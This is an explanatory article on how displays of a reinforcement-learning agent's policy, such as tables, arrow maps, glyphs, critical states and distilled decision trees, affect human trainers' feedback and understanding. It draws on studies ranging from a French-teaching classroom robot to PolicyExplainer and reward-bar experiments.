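# Showing human trainers a reinforcement-learning agent's policy: how policy displays affect feedback and learning

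## Policies, human trainers and what a trainer can see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Usually an engineer programs the reward in advance, such as points in a game or a penalty for hitting a wall. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person supplies some or all of the reward by watching the program act and marking its actions as good or bad. This lets people who cannot write code train a robot or a game character, and their knowledge can shorten a process that may otherwise take millions of trials.

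The trainer normally sees only the actions the program takes. They can't see what it would do in other situations, including any mistakes it would make. A policy display shows what the program would currently do in each situation it might meet, for example in a table or as arrows on a map. These displays are meant to help people give better feedback, so that the program learns faster.

### A robot with five questions

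In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues, 2025), children aged eight and nine at a British primary school taught French to a small humanoid robot. In the vocabulary game, a tablet showed an English word (hand, head, foot, belly or eye) with three possible translations. The robot picked one, and the child pressed a button to mark it correct or incorrect. Each session had fifteen such rounds.

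This small game illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The robot is the agent, the thing that acts and learns. A state is a situation in which the agent has to choose. Here each state is a question on the screen, so there are five. An action is a choice open to the agent, here one of three answers. Reward is a number that scores what the agent did, here +1 if the child pressed "correct" and −1 if the child pressed "incorrect".

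A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action if the choice is random. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write it as $\pi(s,a)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The robot has five states and one fixed action in each, so its whole policy fits in a table of five rows. The table below is an invented example of that policy partway through a session.

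| State (the question) | Action (the robot's current answer) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| hand | la main | la main |
| head | la tête | la tête |
| foot | **la main** | le pied |
| belly | le ventre | le ventre |
| eye | **la tête** | l'œil |

The first two columns make up a state-action mapping, and showing them to a person is about the simplest policy display there is. A child who knew the words would immediately see that the rows for "foot" and "eye" are wrong. In a real round, the child sees only one question and one answer. If the question is "head", the answer is right, and nothing on the screen reveals the two faulty rows.

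With three possible answers to each of five questions, the robot could have any of 3⁵ = 243 policies, and seeing one answer still leaves 81 possible. Coverage, the share of relevant states in which the trainer has seen or judged the agent's behaviour, is one in five after the first round. Even after all five questions, the child may not know the robot's current policy, because the feedback the child gives after seeing each answer may change it. If the child marks the answer to "foot" as "incorrect", the robot might switch to either of the other two answers, and the child cannot see which until the question comes up again.

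### The numbers behind the rows

The agent bases its choice in each row on action values, or Q-values, which are its estimates of the long-run reward from taking each action in a given state. The robot keeps fifteen, one for each pairing of question and answer. After each button press, it moves the relevant value towards +1 or −1, a learning rule from the TAMER framework. The action with the highest value in a state is the greedy action. Suppose the values for "foot" are 0.3 for "la main", 0 for "le pied" and −0.3 for "le ventre". The robot will wrongly answer "la main", quite possibly because a child pressed the wrong button earlier.

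In the vocabulary game, the children's marks were right 89% of the time on average, or one or two mistaken marks per session. In a companion game on French grammar, the average was 74%, or about four mistakes in fifteen marks.

In the quiz an answer earns its mark immediately, and the robot's update has no term for anything that comes later. Most tasks are less forgiving, since an action also decides which situation the agent faces next. Najar and Chetouani give the standard definition for that case:

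$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. The sum runs over the possible next states $s'$ and weights each by its probability. $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the total reward the agent can expect from $s'$ onward if it follows its policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. An action that earns nothing now can therefore have the highest value, as when a cooking robot picks up a spoon it will need three steps later. A trainer who sees only the robot taking the spoon from the shelf has to guess what it will do next.

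An agent that always took the greedy action might never try a better one, so agents also explore by taking actions that do not currently look best. A common scheme takes the greedy action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. The classroom robot answered at random at first and relied more on its estimates as the marks came in. Exploration makes the policy harder for a trainer to infer, because a strange action may be an error in the policy or exploration, and the two look the same to the trainer. Marking the action "incorrect" is fair in either case, but a trainer who mistakes exploration for the agent's usual behavior will misunderstand the policy.

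### What a trainer can tell the agent

When the robot answers "la main" for "foot", the child can mark the answer wrong. This is evaluative feedback, a judgement on an action the agent took. A trainer can give it by pressing a button, choosing a number on a scale or saying "Bravo!". Corrective feedback supplies the action the agent should have taken, in this case "le pied". With three possible answers, "incorrect" leaves two candidates and a correction leaves one, and the difference grows with the number of actions. After a wrong answer in the classroom, the robot and the child went over the right one together, but the robot's update used only the −1. A child could easily have thought the robot now knew the word.

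In a demonstration the teacher performs the task, so the child would take the quiz and the robot would copy the answers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration as independent of any particular thing the agent has done, whereas a correction improves on a flawed stretch of the agent's behaviour. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that demonstrations typically cover a whole episode and corrections a few steps.

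Trainers can also state a preference between two stretches of behaviour. Researchers use such comparisons widely because they assume people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. A child who watched two runs through the quiz, one with three right answers and one with four, could rank them without having to say which row was wrong. Najar and Chetouani class preferences as a kind of evaluative feedback, as do Metz and colleagues, but "evaluative feedback" more often means a judgement of behaviour taken by itself, which is what it means here.

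How much a trainer needs to see depends on the form of feedback. A person can demonstrate the right answers without knowing anything about the agent's policy, but will waste effort on rows that are already correct. Someone who gives verdicts or corrections has to wait for the agent to act, unless a display lets them go straight to the faulty row. Experiments with simulated trainers don't capture this difference. Metz and colleagues trained agents on six types of feedback across ten tasks and found that no type was best on every task. However, a program generated all the feedback from the behaviour of expert agents, so the experiments didn't test how feedback depends on what a human trainer notices.

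### Early trainers, and Sophie's kitchen

The idea of teaching machines the way we teach people is as old as artificial intelligence. Najar and Chetouani trace it to Alan Turing, who in 1950 imagined pointing things out to a machine and naming them, and to John McCarthy's 1959 design for an "Advice Taker" that could learn by being told. The first advice-taking system to be built, around 1981, took written rules and rules of thumb for playing cards. Human reward came into reinforcement learning later. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) names Cobot, a 2001 software agent whose reward function many users shaped together, as one of the first systems with a person in the loop.

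Most of this early work treated a person's reward like any other reward from the environment, as a score for what had just happened. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested whether people use reward that way. Eighteen participants trained a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen with on the order of 10,000 states and two to seven actions in each. They dragged a mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to attach the reward to it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback messages and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

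Many of them tried to guide Sophie's next action anyway. Fifteen of the eighteen rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of her. An empty bowl or tray on a shelf is not progress in baking, so the researchers interpreted these rewards as guidance to pick the object up next. For eight participants, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. Some of this may have been confusion, since one group said in interviews that they had not understood what the object rewards did. But others said they had used them to point to the next object.

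Sophie's learning algorithm could not interpret a reward as a request. It treated a click that meant "take the bowl" as praise for the kitchen's current state or for the action just finished, which could strengthen behaviour the trainer never meant to endorse. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) also noticed people giving feedback about future actions in informal tests. They suggested that people infer what the agent is about to do and react to that, much as they would shout at a child walking towards a dangerous street. The classroom robot's feedback buttons appeared only after the robot had answered, so trainers had little opportunity to give such feedback.

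In the kitchen study, an average of 69.8% of rewards were positive. Most participants gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing much right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to them.

The other result is that the ratio of rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected participants to give less feedback over time. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Many said Sophie improved in sudden stages. Its action values had been changing all along, but the effect tended to show only when the agent started again after a failure. This timing is a problem because an algorithm of Sophie's kind benefits more from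 early rewards than from late ones. A display of the policy might have let people see the change as it happened. That is a conjecture from a study of eighteen people and one task, without such a display, but it is a good part of the reason to try one.

### Transparency and the loop

Researchers often call for learning agents to be more "transparent", which is a broad term. Thomaz and colleagues wanted the learner to reveal more of its internal state, including how uncertain it was. Policy displays involve a narrower sense, in which an agent is transparent when the trainer can tell what it would do.

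A list of answers doesn't show the reason for each answer. In the five-row table, the errors under "foot" and "eye" look alike, but they could have different causes. "Foot" might be wrong because a child pressed the wrong button, while "eye" might not have come up yet, so that its three values are equal and the table records an arbitrary pick. A trainer can correct both rows without knowing the difference, at least in a quiz where each row is independent of the others.

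A trainer's feedback depends on what they can tell about the agent. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier work that trainers seem to judge an agent by comparing the policy they infer from its behaviour with the policy they want. If they infer the wrong policy, their feedback responds to that policy instead of the agent's actual one.

With a display in place, training runs in a loop. The display shows some or all of the agent's policy, and the trainer uses it to judge what the agent would do and gives feedback accordingly. The agent then updates its policy, so the display is out of date until it is refreshed. In the quiz, a child sees "la main" beside "foot" in the table and either waits for that question to come up or, if the system allows it, corrects the row directly. The agent raises the value of the right answer or lowers that of the wrong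 one, and a new table shows whether the row has changed.

Each link can fail separately. A display that lists only greedy actions omits any randomness in the agent's choices. People misread displays, and a trainer who reads one perfectly may still not know the right answer, as the 74% in the grammar game suggests. The update may then have an effect the trainer did not intend, as happened with the clicks on the empty bowl. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell that their feedback improved the policy.

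Arzate Cruz and Igarashi give the usual description of interactive reinforcement learning, in which the user observes the agent's behaviour, evaluates it and gives feedback. A policy display changes what the user can observe, and it is easy to build when the whole policy fits in a five-row table. Sophie's kitchen would need a table of about 10,000 rows, so the designer of a display for such an agent has to decide what to leave out.

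## How a learned policy is turned into a display

For a small task, a few lines of code can turn an agent's action values into a picture of its policy. Pierré's *Frozenlake benchmark* does this for FrozenLake, a practice game in which the agent crosses a frozen lake square by square and tries to reach a treasure without falling into a hole. The agent keeps its action values in a table with a row for each square and a column for each of its four moves. To draw the policy, the code finds the largest value in each row and prints an arrow for that move on the square.

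Squares where the largest value is still zero stay blank. Without this rule, the code would print a left arrow wherever the agent had learned nothing, because "left" is action number 0. The rule works for FrozenLake, where rewards are never negative. In a task where the agent loses a point at every step, all of a square's values could be below zero, and the same code would leave the square blank even if the agent had learned a lot about it.

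### Four squares, four arrows

Take an invented lake of four squares, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. The treasure lies just to the right of D. Reaching it earns 1 and every other step earns 0. Partway through training, the table might look like this:

| Square | Left | Down | Right | Up | Arrow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (top left) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | ↓ |
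| B (top right) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | ↓ |
| C (bottom left) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 | ↑ |
| D (bottom right) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | → |

On this map, an agent that starts in A goes down to C and back up to A forever. Pierré's real agent would not get stuck, because "down" and "right" tie in A and it breaks ties at random. About half the time it would go right from A and continue through B and D to the treasure. The map shows only "down" in A because the drawing code always takes the first of the tied moves in its list.

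In C there is a near-tie. "Up" leads by 0.01, and the arrow looks as definite as the one in D, where "right" leads by 0.25. How much this matters depends on how the agent turns values into probabilities. One rule is the usual mix of greedy and random actions, here with 10% random. Another, called softmax, makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its value:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

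The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the agent favours the best action. With $\tau = 0.1$, the two rules give the following chances that the agent makes the move on the map:

| Square | Arrow drawn | 10% random | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ↓ | 47.5% | 44% |
| B | ↓ | 92.5% | 87% |
| C | ↑ | 92.5% | 33% |
| D | → | 92.5% | 88% |

Under softmax, the agent in C follows its arrow only one time in three. A designer can avoid this mismatch by drawing all the probabilities, for example as four arrows of different lengths. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) presents a similar approach in Vizarel, a tool for researchers that can draw a histogram of the agent's action probabilities and show how it changes over time.

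The map also needs redrawing as the agent learns. Suppose the agent in C tries "right" and lands in D. Its learning rule moves the old value part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted best value in the new square. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the new value is 0.55 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.55) ≈ 0.70, and the arrow in C turns to point right. But if the agent steps down from B instead, the value of that action rises from 0.80 to 0.83 and no arrow moves. An arrow map shows an update only when it changes which action has the highest value. It would have shown the trainers in Sophie's kitchen each change in the policy as it happened, but little of the gradual change in values that led to it.

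The maps in Pierré's tutorial average the tables of 20 separate training runs, so the arrows may not match the policy of any of the 20 agents. In that respect, the maps are unsuitable for a trainer.

### Heatmaps, saliency maps and reward displays

Pierré's maps include a value heatmap, which is easy to confuse with a policy display. It colours each square by its largest action value, so in the example D would be darkest and C palest. The colour shows how much reward the agent expects from that square onward, but not which way the agent will move. Swapping the values for "up" and "right" in C would turn its arrow but leave its colour the same.

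A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most influenced an agent's choice. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers have applied such maps to agents that play video games from the screen image. In the table-tennis game Pong, the map might highlight the ball. This would show a trainer that the ball mattered, but not whether the paddle was about to move up or down.

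A reward display shows the reward the agent received. Vizarel plots the reward at each step and, if an engineer built the reward from several components, can plot each component separately. For the four squares, the plot would be flat at 0 with a single 1 at the end, whichever route the agent took. A reward display can help an engineer find a badly designed reward, but the trainer still has to work out the policy.

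### Slices, and the Saarland tool

An arrow map doesn't have room to show every state once a state includes more than a position. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes implicit communication, where the teacher watches the robot, from explicit communication, where software processes what the robot has learned into a signal for people. Every policy display is explicit. The more processing a large task requires, the less accurately the display may represent the policy.

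In slicing, the mildest form of processing, the designer fixes some of the state variables and draws a map of the rest. Groß, Klauck and colleagues use slicing in the tool they present in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*. In Racetrack, a car has to cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. A state consists of the car's square and velocity, and the agent can accelerate in any of eight directions or keep its velocity.

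The user picks a velocity, and the tool runs the policy on every free square at that velocity and draws a symbol, or glyph, on each. The display is exact for those states, but it can mislead the user because it leaves out every other velocity. The smallest of the three tracks has 233 free squares and 121 possible velocities, so displaying one velocity shows only 233 of 28,193 states. A policy that steers well from a standstill may still crash at speed. The user can select several velocities at once, but the tool then has to fit several smaller glyphs into each square.

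The simplest glyph is a raindrop whose tip points in the direction of the chosen acceleration. Its colour repeats the direction, so that the map stays legible from a distance, and a black disc stands for "keep the same speed". Like the arrow, it hides near-ties, so the tool offers two more detailed glyphs. One of them averages over all nine actions:

$$\vec{d} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \omega_i\,\vec{a}_i$$

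Here $\vec{a}_i$ is the direction of action $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its action value, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A long drop means that the values clearly favour one side. Averaging can also mislead. If accelerating left and accelerating right are equally good and the other actions have a value of zero, the two cancel out and the tool draws a black disc, which means "keep the same speed" in the simpler view.

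The Q-Glyph, the most detailed display, shows all nine values. A ring in the middle represents keeping the same speed, and eight spikes around it represent the accelerations. The spikes point outwards for positive values and inwards for negative ones. In one maze, the raindrops showed an agent correctly leaving a dead end. The Q-Glyphs on the same squares showed that the values of the other accelerations barely differed, and the researchers preferred an agent with a different discount factor.

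Even the Q-Glyph can hide differences between actions. Rewards in this version of the task run from −100 to 100, and by default the tool shows any value below −100 as −100. The networks predicted some values below −1,500, so a bad action and a much worse one can look the same. Users can switch to the full range, or click on a glyph to run the policy from that state and watch where the car goes. The tool evaluated ten policies on 5,825 states each in about a quarter of a second, which is fast enough to redraw the display during training.

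### Samples, critical states and storyboards

Slicing only works if the designer can list the states. A swinging pendulum has infinitely many angles and speeds, so the designer has to sample them. Vizarel runs a saved policy for a number of episodes and records what happens. It can project these records onto a scatter plot in which similar ones lie close together. The user can then circle a group of points to see a histogram of the actions in that group.

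Sampling leaves out whatever the agent did not encounter, including situations that it avoids or has not yet learned to reach. Deshpande and colleagues advise running enough episodes to cover the state space well. Flattening records with many variables into a two-dimensional plot also distorts some of the distances between them. Vizarel's scatter plot can also draw on the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the agent learns. Some actions in the buffer may come from earlier versions of the policy, so the buffer is an unreliable guide to the current one.

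Instead of a broad sample, a designer can show a few states where the choice of action matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call these critical states. Their method takes the policy or its action values, together with a threshold $t$, and returns a short list of states with the agent's action in each. A state makes the list if the best action is much better than the average one:

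$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

For the four squares, the left-hand side is 0.10 in A, 0.23 in B, 0.03 in C and 0.24 in D. With a threshold of 0.2, the display would show B and D, where the agent is right, and omit C, the one square where it is wrong. The display selects states using the agent's own estimates, so it omits a state whose importance the agent has not learned. Huang and colleagues call this a false negative and give the example of a self-driving car that does not treat a red light as critical. A person who knows the task might notice the omission, but only if they think of the missing state unprompted. Huang and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to trust a finished robot, but the omission is more serious for a trainer who is looking for mistakes.

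Huang and colleagues also give a definition based on probabilities, in which a state is critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This definition would fail on an agent that acts greedily 90% of the time, because its action probabilities are equally lopsided in B, C and D. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by training their agents to act as randomly as possible wherever doing so reduces reward only slightly.

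Trajectory abstraction condenses stretches of play into a storyboard. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) starts with recorded frames from Atari games. A neural network compresses each frame to a short list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups frames that are close in appearance and time. The network then turns the midpoint of each group back into an image. The user sees these images as linked points on a map and in a row along a slider.

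The storyboard shows which situations follow one another, but the viewer has to infer the actions in between. The midpoint images are reconstructions, so they may show moments that never occurred in the game. The clusters also may not match how people divide up a game. One of the nine people in the pilot study said so many frames were missing that connecting the clusters with the state of the game took "a mental leap".

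### Fitting a decision tree

Many agents have no table at all. They store their policy in a neural network, whose thousands of internal numbers mean nothing to a reader. A common solution is to fit a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER. It takes a trained network, its action values and a simulator of the task, and works as follows:

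1. Run the network on the task and record each state it meets, with the action it takes there.
2. Draw a sample from these records, favouring states where the worst action would lose the most reward, and fit a tree to it.
3. Let the tree control the agent. Label each state it reaches with the action the network would have taken, and add these to the records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and keep the best tree.

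Letting the tree take control matters because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never have visited. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly on a version of Pong that supplied the positions of the ball and paddle. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

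The usual measure of the error a tree adds is fidelity, the share of states in which it picks the same action as the original policy:

$$F = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}[\,T(s) = \pi(s)\,]$$

$D$ is a set of test states, $T(s)$ is the tree's action and $\pi(s)$ is the original policy's action. The bracket is 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. For the four squares, a tree could check only whether the agent is in the top row, then choose down if it is and right if it isn't. This matches three of the four arrows, so the tree's fidelity is 75%. They differ in C, where the tree goes right and the agent goes up. The tree is the better policy, so a trainer who read it would not learn from it that the agent's action in C needed correcting.

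The same thing happens in larger tasks. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree with 100 endpoints to a network that manages a simulated power grid by switching connections. The tree agreed with the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network, so a trainer shown the tree would see a better policy than the one in training. The 78.3% figure covers only states in which the grid was under stress, because the researchers collected no others for fitting the tree.

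A model with high fidelity can also perform poorly. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple model with 82.9% fidelity played Ms. Pac-Man badly, while a tree with 54.7% fidelity played Road Runner slightly better than the original agent. Bastani and colleagues prove that this mismatch can be extreme by constructing a task in which one policy disagrees with the original in a vanishingly small share of states and earns no reward, while another disagrees far more often and earns almost the full reward. A tree with high fidelity can therefore be wrong in the few states that determine the outcome.

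Raising a tree's fidelity usually means making it larger. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to networks that steer a team of drones. Trees up to ten questions deep reached 91.2% fidelity, and trees up to fifteen deep reached 97.9%. Of the remaining disagreements between tree and network, 68% occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range. The deeper trees contained about 1,800 questions. To give people something they can read, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting branches of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a deep tree always yields a rule for a given action, but people can't work through the computation themselves.

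The tree's questions also affect how well it represents the network. With the drones' raw sensor readings, fidelity was only 78.2%, and raising it required hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. In the power grid, the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while most of the tree's questions were about which parts of the grid were connected. An operator might find those questions more natural, but they do not reflect the network's reasons. When the agent's actions are continuous, such as the torque of a motor, a tree with a fixed set of outputs cannot match them exactly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore measures the average squared difference between the tree's outputs and the agent's actions, which stays above zero because of rounding.

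### PolicyExplainer

Mishra and colleagues combine several of these techniques in PolicyExplainer, an interface for people with no background in reinforcement learning. It has eight linked panels:

- Two bar charts count the actions the agent takes and the rewards it receives.
- A scatter plot shows each state as a dot, coloured by the agent's action, with similar states close together.
- A ranked list puts the most critical states at the top, using the same formula as Huang and colleagues, and labels each with its value.
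- A detail panel shows the features of selected states, or a drawing of the scene where one exists.
- A trajectory panel follows the agent from a chosen state to the goal.
- A policy panel has a coloured box for every action in each selected state, with the colour showing the action value and a border marking the agent's choice.
- An explanation panel displays the answers to questions about the policy.

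The user asks these questions by clicking in the policy panel, and the software answers them from a decision tree. For "Why this action?", it follows the tree from the top to the state in question and lists the conditions along the way. For "Why not that one?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent does take the other action and shows both sets of conditions. For "When?", it shows the three rules for that action that cover the most states.

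Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can carry two boxes but has learned to carry only one at a time. In one state, it passes a box that it has room to carry. The policy panel shows that picking up the box has only a slightly lower value than moving on. The answer to the "When?" question then shows that the robot picks up a box only when its hands are empty.

Unlike VIPER, PolicyExplainer fits its tree to the complete list of states, and the tree agrees with the policy in at least 99% of them. This works for a small grid, but a simulation of HIV treatment has continuous measurements, so the researchers first reduced the task to its 568 most important states. High agreement on those states does not guarantee agreement on the states between them.

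One of three HIV researchers who tried PolicyExplainer asked whether the agent could adapt to a physician's response. PolicyExplainer does not support this, because it works from data extracted from an agent that has finished training. To use it in a training loop, a designer would have to extract the data and refit the tree after each update. The new tree might contain quite different questions even if the policy had changed in only a few states.

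## What people infer about a learning agent, with and without a display

Without a display, a trainer has to work out the policy from what the agent does. Hilpert and colleagues ran two studies of what people conclude from watching alone. Participants watched recordings of agents learning a task and imagined that they were going to teach the agents, but gave no feedback. The researchers left feedback out because people who are teaching expect the agent to react to them, and this expectation can bias how they interpret its behaviour.

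### Watching an agent learn

Nine people took part in the first study, five of whom had some experience of reinforcement learning. They watched an agent learn FrozenLake on grids of 16 and 64 squares and said aloud what they thought was going on in its "brain". The interviews produced 264 statements, and 127 of them fell under four themes:

| Theme | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | "It is trying to avoid the ice" |
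| Knowledge | 36 | "he knows exactly which tiles to not step onto" |
| Decision making | 50 | "It is just trying out different moves" |
| Learning mechanisms | 18 | "it is just mapping certain actions to certain states" |

The last remark is close to the definition of a policy. Most of the others describe the agent much like a person, and the question about its "brain" may have encouraged this. For the second study, the researchers used more neutral questions and replaced the game's elf with robots.

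This time 34 people filled in an online questionnaire about two robots. A cleaning robot had to cross a room to the exit, picking up dirt and avoiding vases. This task was FrozenLake with new pictures, and the agent again kept its action values in a table. The other robot, an arm whose policy was a neural network, had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. Participants watched clips from the beginning, middle and end of each robot's training. After each of the six clips, they answered one open question on each of the four themes, which gave 816 responses. The researchers divided these into 1,105 statements.

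People could tell how much each robot had learned, and their estimates closely followed the rewards it was earning. They were less successful at explaining how the robots worked. One participant thought the cleaning robot had "split the room into four quadrants" and searched them from right to left, but the robot used a table with a value for each move in each situation, and nothing in it represented a quadrant. In 90 statements, people described the robots as choosing actions for their expected results. This is partly right, because action values estimate future reward. But some imagined the robot "calculating the right path", though the cleaning robot only looked up the best move for its current situation.

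Some people inferred goals that the agent did not have. In the first study, one participant thought the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward included nothing for safety. A trainer who believed this might expect the agent to avoid holes even in parts of the lake where it had learned nothing.

People also saw randomness, which is harder to judge. The researchers put 49 statements about decision making in a group they called "undirected", which included "mostly moves at random" and "trial and error". An agent that has learned nothing may move at random, but a viewer who concludes from a few exploratory moves that every move is random will miss the agent's policy. The clips in the second study came from saved versions of the policy, so some of the behaviour that looked random may have followed a consistent but bad rule. These misreadings matter for training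 because a trainer may praise or criticise the same action depending on what they believe about the policy.

The studies by Hilpert and colleagues show what kinds of things people infer about an agent, but not how often people understand its policy correctly. The researchers did not score the statements as right or wrong, and they never asked anyone to predict what the agent would do next. They also did not check whether a second person would sort the statements the same way.

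### Asking what the agent will do

The standard way to test what a person has inferred about an agent's policy is to describe a new state and ask which action the agent will take. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, define a user's knowledge of a policy as the share of all states for which the user would correctly predict the agent's action. This is the same as the fidelity measure for decision trees, except that it compares the policy with the user's predictions instead of the tree's. A large task has too many states to ask about each one, so researchers test a sample.

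Several evaluations of displays leave this test out. Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer, which answers questions with pictures, with an interface that answered the same questions in text. Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used both to study a taxi that picks up and drops off a passenger. They read nine explanations in each interface, told the experimenter when they thought they had understood, and rated the explanations on a seven-point scale. Everyone rated PolicyExplainer's explanations 6 or 7 for ease of understanding, and nobody rated the text explanations above 5. All ten preferred the pictures, and some gave up on the text.

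These ratings show that the students found PolicyExplainer much more pleasant to use than long, repetitive sentences. None of them had to predict a move, so the ratings don't show whether they knew the taxi's policy. The three HIV researchers who tried the treatment version didn't have to predict the agent's choices either. One noticed a cluster of similar patients and concluded that the agent had learned to give them the same drugs. That is a sensible reading of the scatter plot, but it doesn't test whether the researcher could say what the agent would prescribe for a new patient.

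*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) used a matching task, in which people watched a clip of a Pac-Man game and judged whether a saliency map came from it. They were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second. They learned to read the maps a little better, but someone can match a map to a clip by finding the same objects in both, without knowing where Pac-Man will go.

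Takagi and colleagues used a harder matching task to test their storyboards. Nine people watched an agent play an Atari game and had to pick the matching recording from six, each by a different agent. They did this for five games, once with full animations of the six recordings and once with storyboards. Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the two formats in any game. The researchers take this as a sign that the storyboards kept the important information, but with nine answers per game in each format, the pilot could have missed a large difference. One participant also described skimming the storyboard frames to compare them with the original animation, which depends more on visual comparison than on understanding the policy. Most participants still said that the storyboards were more useful than animations alone.

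### Better descriptions, mixed predictions

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) measured how well people could describe an agent and predict its actions. The 124 participants were students who had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, it had to attack an object in one of four quarters of the map, so a random guess had about a 25% chance of being right.

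The researchers compared two kinds of explanation. Saliency maps showed which properties of the objects most affected the agent's estimates. Reward bars split each action value into six parts, one for each type of reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Each $Q_c(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the future reward of type $c$ from action $a$. An attack might have a tall positive bar for destroying an enemy fort and a small negative one for damage to a friendly fort. The agent chose the attack with the highest total, so the bars showed both its choice in that state and the trade-off behind it. One group saw the saliency maps, another saw the reward bars, and a third saw both. A control group saw only what the agent did and how the score changed, much like a trainer without a display.

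Participants always predicted the agent's move before seeing it and its explanation, so the experiment tested whether explanations of earlier moves helped them predict the next one. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

People who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Those who had seen reward bars, with or without the maps, also did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

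Reward bars also helped some people find a fault that the agent's behaviour did not show. The agent predicted large penalties for hitting its own side, even in many cases where it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these values during exploration, when some of its random attacks did hit friendly objects. Its final policy appeared never to attack a friend if it had another option, so an arrow pointing at its chosen target would not have revealed the problem. Eight of the 124 participants noticed it, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

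The predictions did not show the same improvement. No group got better over the 14 decisions, and the most helpful explanation changed from one decision to the next:

| Decision points | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | Easy to predict without help | At least 75% of the control group were right |
| 6, 9, 11 | Too much information for some | The control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst |
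| 4, 7 | The agent ignored an enemy tank | Accuracy was low, but higher with reward bars |
| 10, 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group did better than guessing |

At the sixth decision, a member of the control group correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who had both explanations predicted wrongly after trying to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthy targets. At the fourth decision, 77% of participants were wrong, often because they expected the agent to protect a friendly city from a tank. The reward bars could have corrected this expectation, since they showed that the agent assigned more value to destroying forts.

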